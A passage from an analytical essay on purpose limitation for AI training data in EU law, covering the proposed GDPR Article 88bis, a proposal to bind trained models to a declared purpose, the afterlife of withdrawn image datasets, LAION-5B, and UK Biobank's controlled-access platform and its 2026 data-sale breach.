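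This gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from their models, which protects the people concerned. It also means that a developer could break the law in training and leave others with a model they may freely use. The main deterrent is the authorities' power to impose corrective measures, which include fines and orders to erase part of the dataset. Where erasing part isn't possible, authorities can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that would be proportionate. An erasure order works against a company that has not released its model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the order does not remove their copies, and if the model is anonymous, the EDPB's reasoning gives an authority no ground under the GDPR to pursue those people.

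The EDPB's three scenarios all concern training without a legal basis. It did not analyse what follows if a developer had a legal basis but reused the data for an incompatible purpose. Purpose limitation exists to prevent such reuse, but the consequence of this breach for the finished model is unsettled.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI training to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A new Article 88c would have recognised the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have had to pass the necessity and balancing tests, minimise data, be transparent and offer an unconditional right to object. The Commission also proposed a definition of scientific research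 that expressly allowed for commercial aims. This wider definition could have mattered as much as Article 88c, because it would have let more AI developers skip the compatible-use test.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, adopted a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. They saw no need to add legitimate interest as a basis for AI, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. This is consistent with Opinion 28/2024, under which developers can already use that basis if they meet its conditions.

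The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, at first cut much of the Commission's text. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise had dropped the new definition of research. Negotiators instead wrote in a recital that a systematic method is one sign of scientific research and that research can take place in industry as well as universities. In a second compromise, dated 15 April, the governments also rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, proved premature.

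In June, ambassadors were due to approve a text that still lacked the AI clause, but they took it off the agenda after a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft had brought the clause back as Article 88bis. European teachers' unions urged governments to reject the article in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). The Council adopted the clause on 21 October as part of its mandate, its position for negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission.

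Under the mandate described in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Article 88bis would allow controllers to process personal data for developing and operating an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test would remain, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. The right to object would be wider than under present law, which attaches it mainly to legitimate interest and public tasks, but weaker than the unconditional right the Commission had proposed.

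Sensitive data, such as health records, could remain in training data only if the developer had collected them incidentally. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, prevent them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. A developer that had already published weights retaining the data probably could not do this. Under a separate Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a recipient who could not identify the people behind them. This could create another exception to purpose limitation, since a company that bought pseudonymised purchase records for training might not have to apply the compatible-use test. The seller would still be bound by purpose limitation because it could identify its customers.

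The privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, with virtually no restrictions on how companies use data they have gathered over decades. Max Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". noyb's account overstates the clause as Cornelißen describes it. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) likewise reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, with a right to object. noyb also attributes the decision partly to German support, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against the mandate, together with Austria and Estonia. The German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen report concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote does not show that Germany opposed the AI clause.

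noyb has a better argument about the safeguards. A controller that relies on legitimate interest must already respect the right to object and take measures to comply with the GDPR, so repeating these duties adds little. A more moderate criticism comes from EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, which warned in March that a special rule for AI risked creating a presumption that reusing data on a large scale is acceptable. An authority or court might read the clause as a sign that lawmakers had already done part of the balancing.

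Supporters mainly want legal certainty. Cornelißen notes that developers already rely on legitimate interest but that its use for training has been legally contested, and the clause would settle that. Industry groups made a broader case for the package when the Council was cutting it back. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* said that overlapping and often contradictory rules raise costs and slow innovation. In FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), European technology associations argued that clear, consistent rules help companies grow and also protect privacy. This argument has some force for small developers, which can't easily afford to argue the same point before several national authorities. noyb replies that the largest companies would gain most because they hold most of the data, which could be true even if small developers also benefit.

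Legal certainty also depends on how the rule is drafted. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticised the Commission's proposal for qualifying the rule with "where appropriate" and for leaving the "operation" of AI undefined. Such a broad, undefined term would do little to end legal disputes, since almost any software that includes a model could count as operating AI.

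None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it will negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. In early October, Ströbele Romero described the camps in the Parliament as still far apart (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

### What purpose still limits

Even if Article 88bis became law as the Council wants, it would settle only whether the developer has a legitimate interest, which is the easiest of the three steps. The developer would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests. The compatible-use test should also still apply, because on Cornelißen's account the clause supplies a legal basis, and compatibility is a separate requirement. The compatible-use test is the main legal obstacle to what Schrems fears, a company training on photographs or messages that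 people entrusted to it many years ago for another reason. Its strength depends on enforcement, and Biega found little.

The test is also easier to avoid for a developer with no relationship to the people concerned. A social network that trains on its users' posts has changed the purpose for which it collected them. A developer that scrapes the same posts can argue that it collected them for training from the start, so the purpose never changed. In its draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB treats an organisation that scrapes a dataset and a developer that later trains on it as each responsible for its own processing, and the scraper is in principle not responsible for the reuse. The balancing test partly corrects for this, because people are less likely to expect a stranger to train on their posts. Still, purpose limitation seems to restrict companies most when they already know their users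 and could ask them.

A stated purpose can limit which data a developer uses to train a model. It does this reasonably well for a model with a narrow task but poorly for a general-purpose model, because an accurate description of that model's purpose covers nearly everything. Detailed statements of the kind the CNIL recommends would help somewhat, particularly if developers had to list excluded functions and authorities checked whether they had excluded them.

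A developer's stated purpose has much less effect after release. Anyone who deploys the model chooses their own purpose and needs a legal basis for whatever personal data they process. A hospital that uses Whisper has the same GDPR duties to protect its patients' recordings no matter how much detail OpenAI gave about the model's purpose. If the weights retain personal data, an authority might still ask whether a new use is compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not bind the next holder to the developer's stated purpose.

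## A proposal to bind trained models to a purpose

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose closing the GDPR's gap for anonymous models with a purpose limitation that applies to the model itself, whether or not it contains personal data.

### A depression detector leaves the hospital

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, imagine a research group at a public university hospital that trains a model to detect depression or anxiety from a person's voice. Psychiatric patients volunteer speech recordings and anonymised medical records for the training. The group follows the rules throughout, and the finished model reveals nothing about any patient. The hospital then passes the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its hotline. On the project's website, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add the example of a company that evaluates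 job interviews, where the model's output would count against applicants who sound depressed.

In an interview for heise online's *AI models*, Mühlhoff said that the hiring example was "not fictitious" because personnel departments already want such systems. Kintsugi, a start-up in Berkeley, California, built a comparable model that looks for signs of depression and anxiety in 20 seconds of speech. It ran out of money while seeking clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration and announced its closure on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory's *Kintsugi shuts down opens depression detection voice AI public domain* (2026). In its closing statement, Kintsugi said it had spent $30 million on the work and would open-source the core of it. TechYes' *Depression detecting AI Kintsugi clinical AI startup shut down* (2026) raised the concern that employers or insurers could use the model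 without clinical safeguards.

The hospital's patients are well protected while the researchers collect data and train the model. The patients know what the study is for, and the GDPR limits the hospital to that purpose. Ethics committees can review the project, although Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think the committees often overlook what might happen to the model later. The GDPR's protection ends once the researchers anonymize the data and the model.

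No safeguard applies to the transfer, so the hospital can copy or sell the weights and no patient has a right to object.

When the company runs the model on an applicant's voice, the GDPR applies again, but it now protects the applicant, and the purpose the patients agreed to no longer matters. The applicant may never learn about the analysis, and refusing it could mean losing the job. *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts hepatitis B from social media activity. An employer could build it into a larger system that only outputs whether to invite someone to interview. The system would never display or store a diagnosis, so a rejected applicant could hardly prove what had happened. Discrimination law is of little help because it relies on that applicant to bring a claim.

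The hospital could also share the anonymised recordings and let the company train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to UK Biobank, a medical research database, which shared anonymised data with insurers.

### What the rule would require

Under purpose limitation for models, a developer must state a model's purpose in advance. That purpose must be compatible with the purposes for which people originally collected the training data. The stated purpose then applies throughout the model's life and binds anyone who later shares, modifies or uses the model.

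An earlier, stricter wording allowed developers to train, use and transfer a model only "for the purposes for which the training data was collected". Read literally, this might stop the hospital from using its own model in routine care, since the patients gave their recordings for research. The compatibility standard avoids this problem but brings back the uncertainty of the GDPR's test. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR's factors somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary, and object that companies apply them to themselves. They don't propose better factors, but they want a democratically controlled body to decide which purposes are acceptable.

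A second rule covers datasets, including anonymous ones. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove what purpose the data was collected for, and must limit the model to that purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this "backward accountability". It would bar the insurer from training on the hospital's recordings, even if several other companies had held them in between.

The developer must also assess how others might reuse the model, including in ways the developer does not intend. If the assessment finds high-risk uses, the developer must register the model in a public database and wait for the authority's decision before publishing the weights. The authority can approve publication, provided the assessment accompanies the weights, or require the developer to offer only hosted access.

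In the hospital's case, the assessment should identify hiring and insurance as likely reuses. The hospital would register the model for diagnosing depression and would probably have to host it. A company that used the model to judge job interviews would break the law, even if it hid the model inside a larger system. These procedures are unfinished. In a talk at Oxford, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) were still discussing criteria for deciding which models to register, monitor or restrict.

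One of the proposal's three objectives is to make everyone who develops, passes on or reuses a model accountable for keeping it within its purpose. Another is to support supervision through a register, where authorities could see which risky models exist and what they are for without first having to establish that a model contains personal data.

The last objective, limiting collective harm, departs most from data protection law. The GDPR's purpose limitation gives people control over data about themselves. But if a thousand patients donate recordings, they make it possible to guess the mental health of someone who donated nothing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that individual consent is the wrong instrument, because each patient would be deciding on behalf of everyone else. They also want to protect public trust in research, since patients may stop volunteering if their recordings end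 up helping insurers.

They go further and argue that merely possessing such a model is a form of power the law should control. This claim is more debatable, because a model that stays on a hospital's server harms nobody. It supports registering risky models better than it supports banning them, since registration is a small burden on the hospital and a transfer is hard to reverse.

### Purpose labels for open datasets

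Backward accountability works only if people can find out why a dataset exists. In the heise online interview, Mühlhoff proposed that open datasets should carry licences that limit the purposes they can be used for. Anyone who received the data would then also receive a record of its purpose.

*Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) had already proposed something similar, the Montreal Data License. It sets out what a recipient may do with a dataset and with any model trained on it:

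- Under a benchmark licence, the recipient may not reuse the trained model at all.
- A research licence allows reuse of the model, but only for research.
- An output commercialisation licence lets a company sell the model's answers but not hand over the model.
- A model commercialisation licence lets it hand over the model as well.

These terms carry restrictions from the data to the model, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want. But they mostly distinguish research from business, and keeping a model from sharing it. If the hospital chose a model commercialisation licence so that clinics could buy the depression detector, an employer could buy it too. A useful purpose label would also have to name a field, such as clinical diagnosis.

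Ruschemeier concedes in the same interview that datasets are much harder to regulate than models. Powerful models require infrastructure that a regulator can locate, whereas data can be anywhere. Ruschemeier also sees no constitutional basis for regulating anonymised data in general, because the state has to justify a restriction by the harm it prevents, and anonymised data generally causes none. This is a serious problem for their own dataset rule, which applies to anonymous data. Ruschemeier suggests a narrower duty, under which large technology companies could train only on data whose origin they can prove. That seems easier to justify and enforce, but it would miss the smaller firms that sell interview software.

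Labels also can't stop anyone who ignores them. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) proposes a technical alternative: the owner recodes data before release so that only one authorised model can use it. In the study's experiments, the recoding withstood attackers who had trained on many recoded examples. Recoding ties the data to a model, though, and somebody could still use that model for the wrong purpose. It also defeats much of the point of open data, which is to let people the publisher has never met use it.

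### A narrow model and a general one

The rule suits the depression detector well. An official can compare what a company does with the purpose "helping clinicians detect depression", which covers diagnosis in a clinic but not screening job applicants. Some cases would be borderline, such as a crisis line that uses the model to decide which callers to answer first, but a regulator could settle them one by one.

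A general language model is much harder to fit under the rule. People wrote its training text for countless reasons, from sharing recipes to asking strangers about an illness. Funta and Kohlenz observe that companies rarely collected their customer data to train models. Almost no purpose for the model would qualify if it had to be compatible with all these original purposes, but almost any would qualify if regulators looked only at the developer's purpose when it scraped the text. An employer could also give the model an interview transcript and ask whether the applicant seemed depressed. The developer may never have intended this use, but analysing text is one of the model's ordinary functions.

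Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that their rule is incompatible with models built without a specific purpose. In the German paper, they argue that even general-purpose models posing a systemic risk, a category in the EU's AI Act for models with unusual capability or reach, should have a limited purpose. Lawmakers would draw up a list of permitted purposes, users and settings through a democratic process. A company could presumably still offer a large language model for translation or legal research, but not for whatever its customers wanted.

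Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier deny that their proposal is radical and cite the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for reusing health records. It allows reuse for purposes such as public health monitoring, statistics and teaching, and prohibits reuse for advertising or for denying someone insurance. But it covers one kind of data in one sector, and Ruschemeier told heise online that even there the permitted purposes are very broad. A list of permitted purposes for language models would have to cover most of what people do with text. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier left that list, the hardest part of the proposal, to later work. The health scheme's prohibitions would be easier to transfer to general models than its permissions, because lawmakers would need to agree only on the uses they want to prevent.

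### Objections and replies

A developer could state a purpose as broad as "assisting users with text", which would exclude nothing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that a purpose can be described at many levels of abstraction, but reply that a public body should decide, not the developer. This should work for the depression detector, but for a language model, the public body would have as much trouble as the developer in finding a purpose that is both accurate and restrictive.

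A developer may also not know what its work will lead to. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) describes the argument that purpose limitation fails because designers cannot identify every relevant purpose at the start. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would accept "basic research" as a purpose for exploratory work and require a new review before anyone put the resulting model to practical use. This is a good answer because the review would happen once there was a specific use to assess.

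Companies can also benefit from stating a purpose too narrowly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were excluding high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their regulatory exposure. Such an exclusion may protect the provider without stopping customers from using the system in those ways. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want authorities to compare declared purposes with actual use, which would require much more inspection than data protection authorities have managed so far.

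Once a model's weights are public, no authority can monitor every downloaded copy. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves write that purpose limitation "is often impossible to enforce" now that powerful models exist. They would therefore control risky models before publication and make some of them available only through a hosted service.

Kintsugi's case shows a difficulty with the proposal. Kintsugi would probably have had to wait for permission to publish its model, and the authority might have required hosted access. But Kintsugi was closing because it had no money, so it couldn't have paid for the servers. Unless a hospital or university had taken over the model, the rule would have kept it from clinicians as well as employers.

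The law could still have some effect on published copies. An authority can investigate a company that sells interview software, because the company has to advertise and its customers can complain. The authority has little chance of catching an employer who runs the model privately. The record of private rules is discouraging. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes a flood of datasets and models that developers built from OpenAI's outputs despite its terms. Legal penalties might deter more people than a contract does, but only if they expect to be caught.

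Many useful models are adapted from models built for another purpose, and the proposal could prevent this. Developers often train an image model on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and then fine-tune it for another task. The Canadian response notes that this technique, called transfer learning, can let them do much of the training on public or non-sensitive data. Without it, a hospital might need more patient records to train a model from scratch, so the rule could increase the use of sensitive data.

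Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would allow new purposes after a review, and they expect people to share more data if they can trust that it will be used only for its intended purpose. Both points have merit, but a review takes time and money, which small laboratories are least able to spare. The two also argue that in most fields the benefits of AI are still speculative while its harms are proven. This argument is less convincing in medicine, because Ruschemeier told heise online that AI already improves imaging there to some extent.

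**Rules on high-risk uses.** Lawmakers could regulate harmful uses instead of the model itself. The EU has largely done this in the hiring example. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment and to systems that analyse voices, as HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) says the exception is narrow and that systems meant to detect burnout or depression at work remain prohibited. An employer in the EU therefore can't lawfully use the hospital's model to screen applicants, and a company can't lawfully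 sell it for that purpose.

The ban does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text, or a call centre that analyses its customers' voices, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* explains. It would therefore not cover the language model that reads an interview transcript or the insurer that analyses calls to its hotline. The AI Act also treats AI for selecting job applicants as high-risk, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that such rules come too late, when the employer already has the model and it may be hidden inside another system.

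Purpose limitation would let an authority act earlier, against the hospital or whoever else passed the model on. Finding a hidden model would still be difficult, although investigators could use a register to learn what to look for. The stronger argument for purpose limitation of narrow models is that a ban covers only the uses lawmakers have thought of, whereas a model registered for diagnosing depression would need a new review before anyone used it for something else. A general language model has no narrow purpose to register, so direct rules on harmful uses seem more practical.

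## Datasets that outlived their withdrawal, and datasets kept under control

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's dataset rule would require anyone who trains a model to prove the purpose for which the data was collected. Publishers have stated purposes for open datasets for years, usually in a licence, so we already have some evidence of how well users keep to them. The best-documented cases are two image datasets of people, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC.

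### Two datasets withdrawn in 2019

MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, which Microsoft researchers gathered from the web and released in 2016 for work on face recognition. Its licence permitted use only for "the limited purpose of conducting non-commercial research" and prohibited passing the data on. DukeMTMC was video from eight cameras on the Duke University campus, which researchers used to test software that follows several people from one camera to the next. Its terms also ruled out commercial use, but a police force could have used the video without breaking that term because government use isn't commercial.

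The creators withdrew MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC in 2019, after an investigation by Harvey and LaPlace criticised how the pictures had been collected and how others were using them. Microsoft told a journalist it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised and admitted violating the university ethics board's rules, but not through any official channel. Neither team clearly told people to stop using the data.

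Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, investigated what happened next. They also studied Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older collection that nobody had withdrawn. They listed each dataset's known derivatives, including relabelled copies and trained models, and used an academic search service to find papers that cited either the dataset or its derivatives. Peng then recorded which papers in a sample of 946 had actually used the data.

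| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data or a derivative | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Original still available | Yes, from two archives | None found |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering trained models | 20 | None found |

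The sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so in 2020, a year after the datasets were withdrawn, researchers probably used MS-Celeb-1M around 270 times and DukeMTMC around 365 times. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier account of the research by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, had already found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences. These counts are lower bounds, because the team could not find every derivative. They also cover only published research, so they largely miss use by companies and government agencies.

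Most of the later use was of derivatives. DukeMTMC-ReID, for example, consists of cropped pictures of individual pedestrians, for testing software that recognises the same person in footage from different cameras. Its makers apparently generated it automatically from labels in the original dataset, and researchers have used it much more often than the original. Of the 41 derivatives in the study, 21 enabled a new application that raised new ethical concerns. Seven added labels to the pictures, such as gender or race.

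The stated purpose was also lost when developers trained models on the data. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that had released models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three kept the non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 used licences that allow commercial use. In an online discussion, one developer said that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't extend to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Whether or not a court would accept that assumption, Microsoft's withdrawal made the licence terms harder to check, because it removed the licence along with the dataset. Anyone who found a copy later could no longer look up the official terms, which prohibited sharing it.

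LFW had a different problem, because its use changed as the technology improved. When its creators released it in 2007, face recognition worked too poorly on everyday photographs to sell as a product. The best accuracy on one LFW task was 84.5% in 2010 and had reached 99.9% by the time of the study. Companies then began to advertise their scores. Before 2014, only 3 of the 38 results on LFW's website came from commercial systems, but after 2016, 41 of 49 did. In 2019 the website added a disclaimer against using LFW to judge whether a commercial product was suitable. A reviewer in 2007 would probably have approved the release, and that might well have been the right decision given what anyone knew then.

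Peng and colleagues recommend that creators continue to manage a dataset after release by announcing any withdrawal explicitly, keeping the licence available, and specifying whether its terms cover trained models. They also recommend that conferences require authors to check that they haven't used a withdrawn dataset. The conference rule seems the most promising, because academics need to publish and a conference can reject their papers. It wouldn't affect a company that never publishes, and Peng and colleagues say that their proposals don't cover malicious users.

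Complete removal also prevents researchers from examining a dataset. Crawford and Paglen, whom the study cites, argue that researchers need to be able to examine the datasets behind systems that affect everyday life. Giving approved researchers access to an archived copy would partly resolve this conflict, but only if the archive held the only copy.

### LAION-5B and the images nobody had checked

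The most urgent concern about LAION-5B was its content. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released the dataset in 2022 to make research on large image and language models possible outside a few companies. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), it has 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, 2.32 billion of them in English. The dataset is an index of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures from the original websites. LAION kept only pairs in which the caption matched the picture according to CLIP, a model built by OpenAI. It also supplied automatic scores for pornographic and toxic content, so it evidently expected the dataset to contain some, and it left further filtering to users.

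In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, reported that the LAION-5B index included links to images of child sexual abuse. The group used a program that reduces each image to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that the researchers checked only a subset of the files, so the true number is probably higher. The researchers reported the original links to law enforcement.

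Until this finding, specialists had assumed that image generators produced such material by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children, according to Fortune (2023). Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* concluded that developers had also trained models directly on abuse images. It's uncertain how much this training contributed to the models' ability to produce the material. The suspected instances amount to about one pair in 1.8 million, and the older explanation could still account for most of that ability.

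LAION took down LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M before Stanford published its report. It put a new version of LAION-5B online in 2024 after removing thousands of links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). LAION-5B is easier to correct than MS-Celeb-1M in one respect, because when a website deletes an illegal picture, the link stops working even for people who still have the old index.

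Removing links does not affect pictures people have already downloaded or models they have already trained. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on LAION-5B, had been free to download since 2022. Runway, the company that published this version, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users had copies and put them back online.

A narrower statement of purpose would not have prevented this, because nobody may lawfully hold these images to train any image generator. LAION could have prevented much of it by matching hashes before release. This would have found only images that child protection groups had already catalogued, but LAION could have done it without having to predict what users would do. Filtering suits this case unusually well because there is an agreed list of what to remove.

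### How UK Biobank vets a purpose

UK Biobank, a medical research charity, has never offered its participants' records for open download. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited 500,000 volunteers, who gave samples, answered questions about their lives and allowed researchers to follow their health records. They agreed that academic and commercial researchers anywhere could use the data for health-related research in the public interest.

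The Oversight Committee report from UK Biobank (2026) describes how the biobank checks applicants. An institution must have a record of legitimate health research and operate from a country not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background and affiliation. Applicants summarise the planned research, confirm that it is health-related and in the public interest, and specify which tier of data they need. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford, reviews applications, and UK Biobank's Access Committee can refer some to an ethics committee or a panel of participants.

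An institution approved by UK Biobank signs a contract, normally for three years, that limits its use of the data to the approved project and forbids it to share or sell the data. It has to report every year and publish its findings. UK Biobank compares the resulting papers and patents with the application, and asks for an explanation if they don't match. Unlike the GDPR's compatible-use test, this form of purpose limitation has a reviewer other than the organisation that wants the data.

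The purpose is still broad. At first, researchers requested particular data to test a hypothesis they had stated in advance. Since 2016–17 they have also been able to get general datasets and look for patterns. This helps in genetics, where a scientist may not know which of thousands of variants matter, but makes it harder to tell when an analysis has gone beyond the approved project.

A dispute about insurance raised the same issue. In 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had provided data to companies developing tools to help insurers predict people's health, although it had publicly promised in its early years to keep insurers out. UK Biobank replied that the companies received no identifiable data and were doing health-related research, which participants had allowed businesses to do. Both accounts can be accurate, because predicting who will develop a chronic disease is health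 research, and insurers would also like to use those predictions to set premiums. The requirement that a project be in the public interest ought to separate the two uses, but it leaves much to the committee's judgment.

The committee's report attributes 31 withdrawals from the study to press coverage of the insurance dispute and 166 to separate coverage of researchers in China. These numbers are tiny for a study of this size, but they are weak evidence that participants approved, since many may never have seen the articles.

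### From downloads to a platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, researchers on approved projects downloaded the data, without names or other direct identifiers, to their own computers. The contract required them to delete it when the project ended. UK Biobank began to move away from downloads because the complete genomes of 500,000 people take up petabytes, and few institutions could download them. In 2021 it opened an online platform where all approved researchers could analyse the genomes on servers in the UK. Other data remained available for download until 2024, by which time more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

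Copies were hard to control even when their holders meant no harm. Journals often require scientists to publish their code, and some scientists uploaded participants' data to GitHub along with it. An investigation in March 2026 found dozens of such cases, according to The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*. The UK Biobank committee found that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their copies after their contracts ended. Some may have deleted the data and forgotten to report it, but UK Biobank can't tell which ones without an audit.

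In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default and blocked downloads of participants' records. Existing projects could keep their copies until their contracts ended, the last of them by April 2027. Researchers could still download their results, which they needed to do to publish them, but nobody screened the files. A user could therefore alter a table of participants' records, label it as results, and download it.

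### The sale listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer individual records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants.

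UK Biobank traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, the lead researcher said someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. The source of the third listing remains unclear. The Next Web reported that genome sequences were among the data for sale, but the committee describes only tables of records, and UK Biobank has never allowed researchers to download whole genomes.

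Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although its contractor got an extract from one of the sellers. The committee acknowledges that much of this account depends on what the hospitals told it. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings.

The weaknesses behind this breach were that people shared accounts and that files could leave the platform unchecked. The committee does not suggest that the approved projects were shams, and a stricter review of their aims would probably still have approved them.

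UK Biobank banned the hospitals it had linked to the listings, and on 23 April it closed the platform to everyone. It plans to check files before they leave the platform, by hand at first and with software from 2027. It had started work on the software before the breach, partly because it had agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 that family doctors' records would not go on the platform without such checks. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reports that the government agreed in February 2026 to give researchers those records in coded form. An organisation that supplies data can therefore demand better controls from the one that holds it, which is easier than imposing them on thousands of users.

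In July, the Department of Health and Social Care issued guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). It centres on the "Five Safes", a framework that covers the data, the projects, the people, the setting where they work and the outputs they take away (Progress Educational Trust, 2026). UK Biobank already followed this framework, but it checked outputs mainly by reviewing publications. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the most important change was the move to a platform that doesn't allow downloads, because the old system had depended on trust.

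### What control can enforce, and its price

In April 2026, UK Biobank had powers that Microsoft and LAION lacked once people had downloaded their datasets. It could lock every user out of the platform on the same day and match the participant codes in a screenshot to the project that had received them. It could also ban a hospital from data the hospital still wanted, which is a more immediate penalty than a lawsuit over a licence. If a volunteer withdraws, UK Biobank can remove that person's record from the platform, but it has to rely on each researcher to remove it from downloaded copies.

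These powers don't extend to everything researchers make from the data. The committee warns that someone could prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and it wants a faster review of this risk. A check on outgoing files could in principle stop a model that retains records. But a model that reveals nobody's record might still pass that check, so controlled access leaves the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close.

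The closure has seriously disrupted researchers' work. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 of them on the day it shut the platform, and stopped computations already running. Some replied that they might miss thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded projects. UK Biobank first expected to reopen in early May. Its chief executive, Collins, later announced phased access from September in *UKB-RAP* (2026), but users were still asking for news in the middle of that month. On 22 October, Collins said that a security firm had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for permission from the government and the health data authorities, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's notice for a December meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), refers to a staged reopening.

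UK Biobank has stopped taking applications for new projects while it restores access for existing ones, and aims to reopen applications in late 2026. It expects its next data release in the first half of 2027, according to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026). Misconduct by a few people has therefore delayed thousands of researchers who did nothing wrong. By contrast, Microsoft's withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M did not interrupt the work of anyone who had already downloaded it.

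Keeping data under control is expensive even when nothing goes wrong, and it can make research harder. Wellcome, a research charity, provided £20 million to set up the platform, and UK Biobank estimates that checking all outgoing files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Some researchers who work with medical images objected to the platform because it lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank had to grant exemptions.

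This expense is easier to justify for the health records of half a million people than for most datasets. LAION could hardly have hosted billions of pictures and supervised everyone who wanted to train on them, and the small laboratories it hoped to help might have been the first to give up on applying. A university team with a few hours of campus video could take the smaller step of deciding on each request itself, which Peng and colleagues recommend for riskier datasets. It would still be sending out copies, so if misuse of the video could do serious harm, the team would have to let researchers work on the team's own computers or not share the video at all.

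## Licences that forbid certain uses of a model

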